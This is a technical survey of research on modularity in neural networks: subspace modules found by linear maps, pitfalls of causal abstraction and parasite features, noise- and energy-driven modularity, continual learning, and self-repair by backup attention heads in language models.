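| Behaviours and activation function | Index for single neurons | Index after rotation | Index after a linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite direction and stronger stimulus, softplus | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
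| Opposite direction and stronger stimulus, tanh | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Motion and colour, tanh | About 0 | About 0 | 0.28 |

The softplus network was already modular at the level of neurons. In the tanh network, ablating the neurons that looked most specialised did so much collateral damage that the index was zero, and a search for a better way to divide up the neurons raised it only to 0.08. Rotating the coordinates first gave a clear double dissociation. So for these two tasks, neurons that look unspecialised are poor evidence that the computation is too. (A linear map scored slightly lower than a rotation in the softplus network even though it is more flexible. The fitting procedure doesn't maximise the index directly, and it can get stuck on imperfect solutions.)

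Separating motion from colour required a linear map. With 15 dimensions in each block, ablating the motion block lowered accuracy on motion by about 39 percentage points and on colour by less than 4, while ablating the colour block mainly lowered accuracy on colour. Saha and colleagues compared this with an older method, which finds the single direction that best predicts the strength of the motion or colour evidence. These directions accounted for about 77% of the variance in the evidence, but deleting one changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point, so being able to read information from a direction does not show that the direction is necessary for the task.

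### Results in image and language models

That last finding matters for the tests on larger models, because Saha and colleagues measured *retrieval* there and did not ablate any behaviours. Retrieval is whether inputs that are close together in a block share the right property.

For images, they fitted the map on photographs redrawn in many painting styles. Training pulled together versions of the same photograph in a content block, and different photographs in the same style in a style block. The test set had 100 photographs in 100 styles each. In Swin-Base, an image transformer, an image's nearest neighbours in the style block shared its style 16 times as often as its nearest neighbours in the content block did. With a rotation the ratio was 7.2, and with groups of whole neurons it was 1.1, close to chance. The corresponding ratios for content were 5.3, 2.6 and 1.02. Most other image models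 gave similar results, but in the ResNet family the ratios stayed below 1.3 even with a linear map.

Saha and colleagues tried to separate grammar from meaning in the 2019 language model GPT-2 XL. They paired each of 627 sentences with 70 paraphrases and 70 sentences that had the same structure but different words. Dividing whole neurons into a grammar block and a meaning block produced no separation, but using a linear map did. With the map, the meaning block found a sentence with the same grammar only about 5% as often as the grammar block did, and the grammar block found a paraphrase about 21% as often as the meaning block did. The grammar result is more impressive because paraphrases often share words, while sentences with matching grammar share very few.

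These results show that linear maps can find separate *information* about content and style, or about grammar and meaning, but not that a model would still recognise objects if someone deleted its style block. Saha and colleagues call this kind of test the natural next step.

These results do not show that single neurons in language models never specialise. When Han and colleagues removed one task's neurons, performance fell far more on other tasks in the same domain than on tasks in other domains. This is compatible with the finding about grammar and meaning, since both belong to the domain of language. Neurons may separate broad domains, while finer distinctions within a domain need a change of coordinates.

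### Can a flexible map create the modules?

One objection is that a flexible enough map could produce a separation that the network does not have. Research on *causal abstraction*, which tests whether a network carries out a particular algorithm, shows how serious this problem can be. In a typical experiment, researchers pick a variable in the algorithm and fit a map meant to put it in a few coordinates. They run the network on two inputs, copy those coordinates from one run to the other, map the result back to the network's activations, and check whether the output changes as it would in the algorithm.

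Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be any invertible function, this test can align any network with any algorithm for its task, under fairly mild assumptions. The main one is that different inputs always produce different activations, which lets the map act as a lookup table that identifies the input and puts the network in whatever state gives the desired output. The theorem also assumes that the network can do the task, but in their experiments a flexible non-linear map aligned even untrained language models with random weights. These models matched, 100% of the time, an algorithm for completing sentences such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango, and Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana".

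Linear maps were much less prone to this, and their success followed the models' real ability more closely during training. The non-linear maps also failed when the test sentences contained new names, so checking a map on new kinds of input offers some protection. Restricting the map to linear functions still assumes something about how networks store information. The assumption is reasonable for language models, since according to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that holds a causal variable in a non-linear form.

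In their own controls, Saha and colleagues took ten motion-and-colour networks and tried 100 random maps on each, all with exactly the same stretching factors as the fitted map. The random maps had an average index of 0.0009, compared with 0.26 for the fitted maps. Refitting with shuffled answers gave an index of 0.010. In Swin-Base, shuffling the content and style labels brought the retrieval ratios back to about 1. The index was also low where it should be, never rising above about 0.05 when one task contained the other or the two shared their core computation, even with the most favourable settings. These controls rule out the simplest version of the objection, that a linear map can separate any two functions.

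*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that even a linear map can combine two real but unrelated directions into a feature that the network does not use. Suppose one neuron is −1 for a male subject and +1 for a female one, and another is −1 for a singular subject and +1 for a plural one. Only the second neuron affects the verb. A linear map can replace them with the coordinates z₁ = gender and z₂ = number − gender. For "the man", z₁ is −1 and z₂ is 0. If we replace z₁ with the +1 from "the woman" and map back to the neurons, number is z₁ + z₂, so it becomes +1 and the verb turns plural. The test therefore suggests that a female subject makes the verb plural, although the gender neuron has no influence on the verb.

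Sutter and Yao's team fitted maps with this effect in real language models. In one case, they found coordinates in Llama-3.1-8B that seemed to hold the "carry the one" step of two-digit addition, because copying them between runs changed the tens digit as expected. But deleting those coordinates lowered addition accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so they were hardly necessary for the task.

In that case, ablation exposed a false feature that copying had not, which supports Saha and colleagues' ablation tests. But when a map is not a rotation, setting a coordinate to zero can also change directions that the coordinate doesn't read. In the example, setting z₁ to zero for "the man" moves number from −1 to 0, which could disrupt the verb. Shuffled labels would not reveal the problem, because gender and number are both real properties of the input. Results that need a linear map, such as the separation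 of motion and colour, are therefore less certain than those that need only a rotation, though Sutter and colleagues prove that rotations can also produce parasite features under stricter conditions. To produce a false module in this way, changing a direction would still have to disrupt one behaviour and spare the other. The behaviours would then be separable to some degree, but the researcher would be wrong about which information drives them.

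### Separate weights and duplicated functions

Researchers can also look for modules among the weights. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, point out that two computations can pass through the same neurons but use different weights, so that the neurons act only as "wires". To find the weights behind a function, they froze a trained network and fitted a *mask*, a list that marks each weight as kept or removed, to perform well on that function, with a penalty for every weight kept. They wanted to know whether different functions used different weights, and whether a network that needed the same function twice reused the same weights.

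Their networks did much better at separating functions than at reusing them. In one experiment, a network received four numbers and had to output a + b and c + d. An efficient solution would learn addition once and use it for both sums. But when Csordás and colleagues removed the weights that an LSTM (a type of recurrent network) needed for a + b, its accuracy on that sum fell to 2%, while its accuracy on c + d stayed at 100%. Removing the weights for c + d had almost exactly the reverse effect. These figures give a double dissociation index of about 0.97.

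The network was highly modular but wasteful, because it had learned addition twice. The duplicate did not make it robust, because the network could not send a and b to the working adder that remained after the ablation. Having two copies of a function makes a network more robust only if each copy can take over the other's inputs and outputs.

In another experiment, a network learned a series of tasks with handwritten digits, each with the pixels scrambled in a different way. The network used new weights in the later layers for each task, even though relearning only the first layer would have been enough to undo the scrambling. It shared weights substantially only once no unused weights were left. Csordás and colleagues suggest that reuse is hard to learn because the same weights have to route data to a module and keep it in a format the module can process.

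A more recent mask study supports this explanation. Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, trained networks on five arithmetic rules, including a + b and a(a + b). They silenced each weight in turn, then extracted a subnetwork for each rule by keeping only the weights that mattered most for it. When training had penalised non-zero weights strongly enough, the subnetworks were compact, and each performed its own rule nearly as well as the full network but did worse on the other rules. Without the penalty, the subnetworks were more diffuse. Shi and colleagues also reused several subnetworks, without retraining, to reproduce a composite calculation, but they set up the new paths between the subnetworks themselves.

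### Fractured entangled representations

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) are more pessimistic in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*. They hypothesise that ordinary training tends to produce *fractured entangled representations*. A representation is fractured if a network has several disconnected versions of what should be one concept, and entangled if behaviours that should be independent affect one another.

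Their main evidence comes from small networks that each draw one picture by taking a pixel's position and returning its colour. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. Kumar and colleagues took a Picbreeder network that draws a skull and trained a second network, with the same architecture but new random weights, to copy its output. The two skulls look the same. Because the inputs are pixel positions, each neuron's activity can also be drawn as a picture. Most of the Picbreeder network's neurons show simple, symmetric patterns, while the copy's are irregular and symmetry appears only at the output. Changing a single weight in the Picbreeder network often has a meaningful effect, such as opening the mouth, whereas in the copy it distorts the whole skull.

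Following Saha and colleagues' argument, one could reply that the copy may be just as orderly in a different set of coordinates. Kumar and colleagues tested this by redrawing the activity along its main directions of variation, and by changing the weights in random directions instead of one at a time. The copy still looked disordered, and the original still changed in meaningful ways. A simple rotation is therefore an unlikely explanation, but this isn't a double dissociation test, because nobody fitted a map to separate the mouth from the eyes and then deleted one of them.

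It is also unclear how far results from the skull network apply to larger models. Kumar and colleagues report that GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in three out of three trials but got chickens, ducks and geese wrong every time, which they see as a sign of separate adding mechanisms. But a single mechanism could make the same mistakes if it received worse inputs from one kind of sentence, and GPT-4 did not make them. The double addition experiment is better evidence of fracture, because its masks identified two sets of weights.

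Gradient descent, the standard training method, does not have to produce such disorder either. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained networks alongside a second network that tries to compress and reconstruct their activity, and rewarded the original networks when their activity was easy to reconstruct. The picture-drawing networks developed more regular patterns. The method also cut the training a small transformer needed before it could solve new modular division problems, by a factor of about 12 in the median run. In these problems, the task is to find the number z for which y × z leaves the same remainder as x after division by 97. Faster learning suggests a better representation, but Sheppard and colleagues did not test whether the method made functions easier to separate.

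The hypothesis's claim of entanglement directly contradicts the case for subspace modules, but the recurrent networks show that some behaviours which look entangled are not. Its claim of fracture is compatible with subspace modules, because a map that separates a + b from c + d would give a perfect dissociation whether the network had one concept of addition or two.

### What a separate subspace allows

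If two behaviours have separate subspaces, someone who knows which subspace belongs to which behaviour can change one behaviour and leave the other alone. They can edit the activations while the network runs, or edit the weights permanently. If the next layer multiplies the activations by a matrix W, and P is the matrix that deletes one subspace, replacing W with WP has the same effect on that layer as deleting the subspace from the activations. The edit targets one behaviour, but it may alter almost every weight in W, and it doesn't make the network any smaller.

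Even when behaviours use separate subspaces, losing one neuron can weaken all of them, as in the mixed four-neuron layer. But the damage may be small in a wide layer. If a direction is spread evenly over 256 neurons, losing one of them lowers its reading by 1/256, or about 0.4%, and losing 26 lowers it by about 10%. Whether the behaviours survive depends on how much error the later layers tolerate, which Saha and colleagues did not test.

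Separating functions by subspace uses up dimensions, although it needs no spare neurons. Motion and colour needed about 15 dimensions each, and a layer of 256 neurons has room for at most 17 non-overlapping blocks of that size. A network with more behaviours than that would need smaller blocks, or some behaviours would have to share directions, and deleting one could then harm another.

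## The case that noise and scarcity produce separate parts

In the capacity argument, modularity and robustness compete for a fixed supply of units. A third view is that noise and scarcity may produce separate parts while a network forms. If parts keep failing, errors can spread along every unnecessary connection, so a network that copes well with noise may also have separate parts. Scarcity might have a similar effect if no part has room for more than one function.

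### Boolean networks that evolve under noise

McCourt, Fiete and Chuang (2023) tested this idea on Boolean networks in *Noisy dynamical systems evolve error correcting codes and modularity*. Each node in such a network is 0 or 1, and at every time step its own truth table determines its new value from the values of a few other nodes. One task was to compute AND, which is 1 if both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. Two nodes started with the inputs, and another node had to hold the answer several steps later. The number of steps varied, so a network had to keep the answer after reaching it.

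After every step except the last, each node independently flips with a probability of about 1%. Three nodes would be enough to compute AND without this noise, with two holding the inputs and one computing the answer. But an input node that flips stays flipped, so one error can make the answer permanently wrong.

McCourt and colleagues evolved 150 populations of initially random networks on AND and on XOR (which is 1 if exactly one input is 1), using mutation and selection for low error rate alone. Over 80% ended up with a lower error rate than a single node's, and the median network's error rate was nearly ten times lower. Luck is an unlikely explanation, because each search covered only about 10⁸ of the roughly 10⁴⁰ possible networks of the kind used for AND, and the results include every population, not just the successful ones.

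Most of these networks had developed error-correcting codes. In a typical AND network of eight nodes, one pattern of eight bits stands for 0 and the opposite pattern stands for 1, so a state with three flipped bits is still closer to the right pattern than to the wrong one. When noise disturbs the pattern, the network returns to it within a step or two.

The codes also protect against permanent damage. McCourt and colleagues took networks that computed AND perfectly without noise, and changed one entry in a truth table or added or deleted one connection. They called a mutation lethal if the network stopped computing AND perfectly. Most mutations were lethal for networks without a code, but only a small percentage were for networks with one. A network with a code was as likely to survive three truth-table mutations in a row as a network without a code was to survive one. A wrong entry makes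 one node output the wrong value in some states, which affects the other nodes in the same way as a random flip, and their rules already correct such flips.

Robustness to mutation could explain why so many populations evolved codes. A network that survives most mutations can accumulate harmless changes until some combination of them gives a better code, while a fragile network would stop working before it got there. Noise is needed to start this process because a weak initial code has no advantage without it. But tests that change one truth-table entry are only indirect evidence of robustness to ablation, since deleting a node is a much larger change.

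Evolution under noise produced modules when the task had parts. For two unrelated AND problems, it produced two groups of nodes with no connections between them, while the same procedure without noise produced networks that looked like random graphs. When the two problems shared an input, the network split into two modules of equal size, each with its own code, and the only links between them passed on the shared input. Noise also favors networks with fewer unneeded nodes, because each extra node can fail. When evolution under noise started from networks that already computed a six-bit function, it removed many of their nodes.

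These networks are modular and robust, but not especially small. Eight nodes do a job that three could do without noise, and two modules with separate codes each need their own extra nodes for protection, like the behaviours in the 30-unit layout. McCourt and colleagues call such codes efficient because the number of bits they store grows in proportion to the number of nodes, but the same is true of keeping three copies of everything. Separate codes also did not always evolve. In a task whose two outputs could be 00, 01 or 11 but never 10, the network used a single code spread over all its nodes. Larger networks were impractical to test because even these experiments took trillions of simulated networks and several months of GPU time.

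### Noise as a penalty during training

*Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (Qian, Liang and Fiete, 2025) applies the idea to networks that learn by gradient descent. Its main network has four inputs, four outputs and three hidden layers of 32 neurons. Each output is a different, randomly generated function of one input, so four separate channels could solve the task. But ordinary training produced networks that mixed the inputs in early layers and unmixed them later.

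Qian and colleagues then added noise to every neuron during training, with a variance proportional to |h|^α, where h is the neuron's activation. With α = 0, all neurons get equally strong noise. With α = 1, the variance is proportional to the activation, as in a Poisson process, which roughly describes how some real neurons fire. With α = 2, the typical size of the noise is a fixed share of the activation, 10% in most experiments. The network's wiring separated into four channels with α = 1 and α = 2, but not with α = 0.

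The reason becomes clearer from the error that the noise causes. If neuron j feeds neuron i in the next layer through a weight Wᵢⱼ, noise in neuron j adds an expected squared error of

σ² Wᵢⱼ² |hⱼ|^α

to the input of neuron i, where σ sets the strength of the noise. With α = 0, the activation drops out and only the squared weights remain. Penalising those is the same as weight decay, a standard method that keeps weights small. Rotating a layer's activity does not change the sum of squared weights, so mixing the channels costs nothing extra. With α = 1 or 2, strong connections from active neurons are expensive, and a rotation can change the total. When Qian and colleagues left out the noise and added this sum to the training loss as a penalty, the wiring still became modular. (Dropout had the same effect.)

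Separation also depended on the activation function. It was clear with a leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative inputs to a tenth of their size, but much weaker with tanh and sigmoid, which level off for large inputs. This fits the results of Saha and colleagues, whose softplus network was modular at the level of neurons while their tanh network was not.

Qian and colleagues tested robustness by adding 10% noise to networks trained without noise. Given enough training data, networks trained with the penalty made smaller errors than networks trained with weight decay, and this advantage appeared together with the modular wiring. In a mixed network, unlike one with separate channels, the first output contains contributions from the other three inputs, which have to cancel. If noise changes two contributions from +5 and −5 to +5.5 and −4.8, the output is off by 0.7.

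This test disturbs every neuron slightly but removes none, so a network could do well on it and still perform badly after ablation. If four channels divide a layer of 32 neurons, each has eight on average, so removing one neuron could seriously impair its channel.

The evidence on generalisation is less direct, because Qian and colleagues built the modular wiring by hand. They trained networks on a bell-shaped function of two inputs, using examples in which both inputs had the same sign. Modular networks, which first processed each input separately, did almost as well when the signs differed, while fully connected networks did much worse. (Two or three of every 20 modular networks learned a different function that fitted the training examples equally well.) Modular wiring can therefore help a network generalise, but nobody tested whether the wiring that noise produces has this benefit.

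In small networks, stronger noise made the wiring more modular but also increased the error on the task. The amount of data needed for modules to emerge grew exponentially with the number of separate functions. To learn that the first output does not depend on the second input, a network needs examples that are close together in every dimension. Qian and colleagues estimate that D functions need on the order of D × mᴰ examples, where m is the number needed for one. With m = 10, that is about 40,000 examples for four functions and 100 billion for ten. Structure may be easier to learn in language than in random functions, but this scaling is a reason to doubt that noise alone would sort a large model's many behaviours into separate channels.

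### When separate neurons save energy

A penalty on activity favours separate neurons for some data and mixed neurons for other data. In *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) worked out exactly where the boundary between these cases lies in a simple model. The layer's activations are z = Ws + b, where s lists the variables to encode, W is a weight matrix and b lists the offsets. Activations can't be negative, as with a ReLU or a firing rate, and a linear readout has to recover every variable exactly. The best code has the lowest energy, which is the average sum of squared activations plus a multiple of the squared weights.

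Let s₁ and s₂ be uncorrelated variables with values between −1 and 1 and an average of zero. A separate code uses the neurons s₁ + 1 and s₂ + 1, with offsets just large enough to prevent negative values. A mixed code uses the neurons (s₁ + s₂)/√2 + b and (s₁ − s₂)/√2 + b, where b is the offset. Apart from the offsets, the mixed code is a rotation of the separate one, so both have the same sum of squared weights and the same total activation variance.

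If all four combinations of extreme values occur, s₁ + s₂ can be as low as −2, so b has to be √2. The squared offsets then add up to 4 for the mixed code and 2 for the separate code, so separate neurons are more efficient. But if one variable is always zero when the other is not, s₁ + s₂ never falls below −1, and b can be 1/√2. The squared offsets then add up to 1 for the mixed code and still 2 for the separate code, so mixed neurons are more efficient.

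| Values of (s₁, s₂) in the data | Average squared activity, separate neurons | Average squared activity, mixed neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Square: (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1), equally often | 4 | 6 |
| Diamond: (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1), equally often | 3 | 2 |
| Diamond on 99% of inputs, square on 1% | 3.01 | 5.01 |

The last row explains the paper's title. The two variables are far from independent, because one is almost always zero when the other is not. Separate neurons still use less energy, because the offsets have to cover even the rarest combination. The theorem depends on the code being perfectly accurate. When Dorrell and colleagues let the code give up some accuracy to save energy, it ignored very rare combinations.

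For any two variables with averages of zero, the theorem says that the best code gives each its own neurons if and only if

(min(w₁s₁ + w₂s₂))² + 2w₁w₂C > (w₁m₁)² + (w₂m₂)²

for all non-zero weights w₁ and w₂. Here C is the covariance of the variables, and m₁ and m₂ are their lowest values. (If a variable's lowest value is further from zero than its highest, its sign has to be reversed first.) There is also a way to draw the condition. For the square and the diamond, the right-hand side corresponds to a circle of radius 1, and separate neurons are best if the shape around the data points encloses it. The square does and the diamond doesn't. Data can therefore lose a small piece of each corner before mixing becomes worthwhile.

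The same pattern appeared in networks outside the theorem's assumptions. Dorrell and colleagues trained non-linear networks to report which region of an image contained a lit pixel and where in that region it was. With penalties on activity and weights, different neurons encoded the two variables. Removing extreme combinations of the variables from the training data produced neurons that encoded both, while correlating the variables but keeping those combinations had less effect. Without the penalties, the neurons did not specialise.

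Their simulations also showed how studies of single neurons can mislead researchers. In a network that tracked three objects with correlated positions, each neuron encoded one object. But to someone who measured only two of the objects, the neurons for the third appeared to respond to both. Some neurons that look polysemantic may therefore encode a single variable that nobody measured.

Modules align with individual neurons here because activations cannot be negative. Without that constraint, rotating the activations would leave the energy unchanged, and separate functions could lie along any directions, as in the networks of Saha and colleagues. In *Convex Efficient Coding*, Dorrell, Latham and Whittington (2026) prove that, under the constraint, all optimal codes contain the same single-neuron responses if those responses differ enough from one another. They also extend the range condition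 to inputs that already mix the variables. This mixing can make the best code mix variables it would otherwise separate, or separate variables it would otherwise mix.

But saving energy is different from saving parameters. The theorem assumes more neurons than variables, and an idle neuron uses no energy. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on rare, independent features. Every combination of such features can occur, so the theorem gives each feature its own neurons if neurons are plentiful and activity is penalized. When the networks had fewer dimensions than features, this kind of data led to superposition. The theory therefore explains when a network with spare neurons will be modular, and it is consistent with the claim that a shortage of neurons forces features to share them.

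A network can mix features even when it has enough neurons to represent each one separately, as Lecomte and others showed in their work on polysemantic neurons. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), random initial weights can put several features on one neuron, and noise or a penalty that favours sparse activity can then keep them there. Noise can therefore preserve mixed neurons as well as break them up.

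### Too few neurons or connections

Scarcity can have the opposite effect when a network already has two modules. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, built networks from two modules of 25 neurons, with many connections inside each module and an adjustable number between them. Each module received one handwritten digit. The network had to output one digit if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit otherwise. Each module could therefore recognise its own digit and send the other module only whether that digit was odd or even.

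Even so, the modules hardly specialised unless their wiring was almost completely separate. Béna and Goodman measured separation with a score, Q, that runs from 0 to 0.5 for two equal modules. At Q = 0.4, only about 11% of the possible connections between the modules exist, but specialisation was still weak, and it rose sharply only as Q approached its maximum. *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (Béna and Goodman, 2021) describes an earlier version of the experiment with 100 neurons per module, in which two of the three measures of specialisation began to rise only when fewer than 1% of the possible connections between the modules existed.

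Smaller modules and fewer connections both increased specialisation. When both modules saw both digits, module size mattered most, and the modules specialised at around the point where one could no longer recognise both digits alone. They did not specialise when the two digits were usually the same, since one digit then largely predicted the other. Specialisation also changed while the network was running. When the modules had many connections between them, specialisation fell as soon as they exchanged information, so an ablation at one time step could give a different result from an ablation at the next.

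Limited capacity here produces modularity by preventing duplication. In a network with capacity to spare, both modules can learn to recognise both digits, which is wasteful but might provide a backup if one module fails. Once each module has room for only one digit, the network wastes less but loses that possible backup. This is almost the reverse of the Boolean networks, whose modules came with plenty of redundancy.

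The experimenters drew the boundary between the two modules themselves, which also matters. A shortage of neurons and connections led these fixed modules to divide the labour, whereas a shortage of weights led to sharing in the network that Csordás and colleagues trained on scrambled digits, which had no such boundary.

### Learning a second task without losing the first

Separate parts may also be useful because later training on one behaviour is less likely to damage another. *When Does Structure Matter in Continual Learning?* (Korte, Pedersen and colleagues, 2026) and *Dimensionality Controls When Modularity Helps in Continual Learning* (Korte, Adriano and colleagues, 2026) suggest that this benefit depends on how many dimensions a network's activity occupies. In both studies, networks learned task A, then task B, and then faced task A again. For each of six plants, a network had to give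 one position on a dial for summer and one for winter. Each task had a fixed angle between the two positions, and the angle for task B was the same as for task A, slightly different or very different.

One design had a single group of 50 neurons. The other had two unconnected groups of 25, one for each task, and a shared output layer. The researchers changed the number of dimensions the activity occupied by scaling all the starting weights up or down. Large starting weights spread activity over many dimensions, while small ones confine it to a few.

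The single and modular networks performed about equally well when their starting weights were large. When the starting weights were small, learning a different rule for task B disrupted task A in the single network, but the modular network still did well on task A. A network can apparently keep tasks from interfering with each other without separate parts if many dimensions are available. Korte and colleagues caution that the starting weights also affect how a network learns, so dimensionality may not be the only cause.

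Separation did not require extra parameters here. Both designs have 50 neurons, but the single group has 2,500 connections among its neurons, while the two smaller groups have 1,250 in total. The modular design needed fewer connections because its tasks did not have to interact before the output layer, and because the researchers sent each task's inputs to the right group. The networks did not learn this division. Korte and colleagues also point out that when tasks are similar, complete separation prevents a network from reusing what it learned on the first task to learn the second.

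## Whether language models carry spare parts, and what this does to circuit explanations

The Boolean networks of McCourt and colleagues evolved protection because noise kept flipping their nodes. Language models face no such errors in normal use, yet some of their behaviours also survive the loss of parts that usually support them. Researchers call this *self-repair*, although no weights change. The outputs of the remaining parts change in the same run, which partly makes up for the loss. Models could contain spare parts, or self-repair could be a side effect of parts that serve other functions.

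### The indirect-object circuit

The best-studied example is in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 144 attention heads. Given a sentence that starts "When Mary and John went to the store" and breaks off after "John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. Wang and colleagues published the circuit behind this behaviour in 2023, and *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured it again. Heads in earlier layers detect that "John" occurs twice and pass this information to the last position. Three *name-mover* heads then attend from that position to "Mary" and raise its score.

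A logit is the score a model gives to a possible next word. The *answer margin*, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", averages 2.57 in the intact model, which makes the right name about 13 times as likely as the wrong one. Eight other heads, the *backup name movers*, do a similar job to the three primary ones but contribute much less.

| Heads removed | Sum of the drops in margin when each head is removed alone | Drop when all are removed together |
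|---|---|---|
| Three primary name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing the three primary heads lowers the margin by only 0.28, so "Mary" is still about ten times as likely as "John". If the eleven heads worked independently, removing them all would lower the margin by 0.67. The actual drop is 1.9 times as large, because neither the primary heads nor the other eight are left to compensate. Removing random sets of eleven heads produces no such excess.

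Gong and colleagues also measured each head's *direct contribution*, which is what its output adds to the margin without passing through later parts. In the intact model, the primary heads contribute 2.52, the backups 0.57, and the other 133 heads together −0.77. When the primary heads are removed, the backups contribute 1.68 and the other heads 0.39. These are increases of 1.11 and 1.16, so about half of the recovery came from heads outside the backup group. Those other heads include two *negative name movers*, which normally lower the score of the right name. A network can evidently make up for a loss by raising the right answer's score more or by lowering it less.

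### From the Hydra effect to two rival accounts

Also in 2023, McGrath and colleagues found compensation between whole layers of Chinchilla 7B, a larger language model. They named it the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when it lost one. Rushing and Nanda's 2024 study, the most systematic up to then, traced self-repair to at least two causes. One is LayerNorm, which rescales the activation vector to a standard size, so if removing a head shrinks the vector, LayerNorm enlarges everything that remains. The other is a small number of late neurons that normally oppose an earlier head's output and do so less when the head is removed. According to *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026), Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism.

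Ahmad and colleagues argue that one mechanism, opposition already present in the intact model, explains most backup behavior. Gong and colleagues instead describe backups as dormant parts that become important once the primary ones fail.

### Finding backups by the growth in their effect

If a backup is dormant, removing it from the intact model changes little, and an ordinary search for important heads will miss it. Conditional co-ablation therefore tests each head twice. It removes the head from the intact model and measures how much the predictions change. Then it removes the primary heads, removes the candidate head as well, and measures the further change. The head's score is the second effect minus the first. (The size of an effect takes in every possible next word, weighted by its probability, so the method doesn't need to know the right answer.)

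Gong and colleagues checked the resulting ranking against the eight known backups using AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. Guessing gives 0.5. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best standard importance score from the intact model. The second measurement alone scored only 0.758, because some heads have large effects whether or not the primary heads are present. Even with the full method, only four of the eight top-ranked heads were known backups.

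Two further tests support the idea that these heads carry out the repair. Gong and colleagues found 16 other sets of three heads whose removal did about as much damage as removing the primary heads. When they removed those sets instead, the AUC averaged about 0.40, so the backups respond to the loss of particular heads rather than to damage in general. In the second test, they removed the primary heads but held the backups at their original outputs, which lowered the margin by a further 0.57. LayerNorm explains only a little of the effect, since the backups kept about 80% of their growth with its scaling fixed.

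Gong and colleagues also prove that importance scores from the intact model can miss a dormant backup completely. Let q be 1 when the primary heads are present and 0 when they are gone. A backup b and an irrelevant head n both have activation 1, and ablation sets an activation to 0. Suppose the answer's score is

q + (1 − q) × (activation of b).

The formula does not include n's activation, so removing n or changing its activation has no effect on the answer's score. While q is 1, the second term is zero, so removing b or slightly changing its activation has no effect either. In this case the two heads have equal activations, gradients and ablation effects, so any measure calculated from these three quantities must rate them equally. When q is 0, removing b lowers the answer's score from 1 to 0, while removing n still has no effect.

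The proof applies to perfectly dormant heads, but the backups in GPT-2 are not perfectly dormant. They contribute 0.57 to the margin of the intact model, and removing all eight harms performance about as much as removing the three primary heads. The proof also doesn't cover every measurement of an intact model. Gong and colleagues ranked heads by how closely their activity tracked that of the primary heads, which identified the backups with an AUC of 0.93. Ranking them by how strongly they attended to "Mary" from the last position gave 0.96, though this requires knowing what a name mover does. The intact model therefore contains good evidence about which heads are backups, but standard importance scores don't detect it.

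The method has less support outside this circuit. Across four types of primary head, its scores had an average rank correlation of only 0.12 with how much each remaining head contributed to the repair. The correlation was positive in 11 of 12 tests, so it is probably real but weak.

### Compensation as a weaker opposition

Ahmad and colleagues had four language models, with seven to nine billion parameters each, judge whether statements were true or false. Every true statement had a false counterpart that differed in one detail. In each model, one or two neurons, which the researchers call the *core*, accounted for a little over half of the total effect on the verdict.

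Ahmad and colleagues then changed the core's activation by degrees instead of deleting it. Suppose a core neuron has activation 4 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. The midpoint, 2.5, carries no information about which statement the model is reading. They set the activation to 2.5 + 1.5λ, where λ is the *dose*. A dose of 1 leaves the neuron as it was, 0 removes its information, and −1 gives it the value for the opposite statement. Standard ablation sets the neuron to zero, which here is a dose of about −1.7 and pushes the verdict further towards "false" than the false statement itself would. Because this dose depends on the neuron's two activations, it varies between pairs of statements, and the experimenter doesn't choose it.

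At each dose, the researchers measured the contribution of parts in later layers. Most of these were single neurons and the rest were directions in the weights of heads and MLP blocks. To measure a part r, they replaced its activation with the value it takes on the partner statement and recorded how far the margin for the right verdict fell. A positive result means that r supports the right verdict and a negative one means that r opposes it. For doses between −1 and 1, the results lay close to a straight line, which they call the affine law:

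E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ.

Here own_r is the part's contribution when the core carries no information, and γ_r is how strongly the part depends on the core. One neuron in the last layer of Mistral-7B, with fitted values own = −0.39 and γ = −0.40, shows how this can look like repair.

| State of the core | Dose | Contribution of the later neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 1 | −0.79 |
| Information removed | 0 | −0.39 |
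| Opposite statement's value | −1 | About 0 |

Removing the core's information raises the neuron's contribution by 0.40. An ablation study would count this as compensation, even though the neuron still pushes against the right verdict, just less strongly. Ahmad and colleagues fitted the line to the results at these three doses, then measured the neuron at doses of ½ and −½. The new results differed from the line by no more than about 2% of the neuron's full range.

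Of the 81 parts they tested downstream of a core, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. For 52 of them, the *counterweights*, the slope was negative, so their contribution rose as the core's signal fell. The other 16, the *relays*, weakened along with the core. These proportions do not describe whole models, because the researchers picked parts whose weights promote or suppress words such as "true" and "wrong". Slopes tended to be larger for parts whose input weights lined up better with the core's output weights (rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82), which suggests that the dependence is built into the network before any ablation. The straight line is only an approximation, since a slightly curved one better predicts the response at intermediate doses, and the response levels off beyond −1.

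Ahmad and colleagues repeated the experiment on the indirect-object circuit by shifting the outputs of two primary name movers towards the values they take when the names in the sentence are exchanged. Seven of the ten later heads in the circuit followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. The strongest was a negative name mover, with a slope seven times that of any other head.

### Where the evidence supports each account

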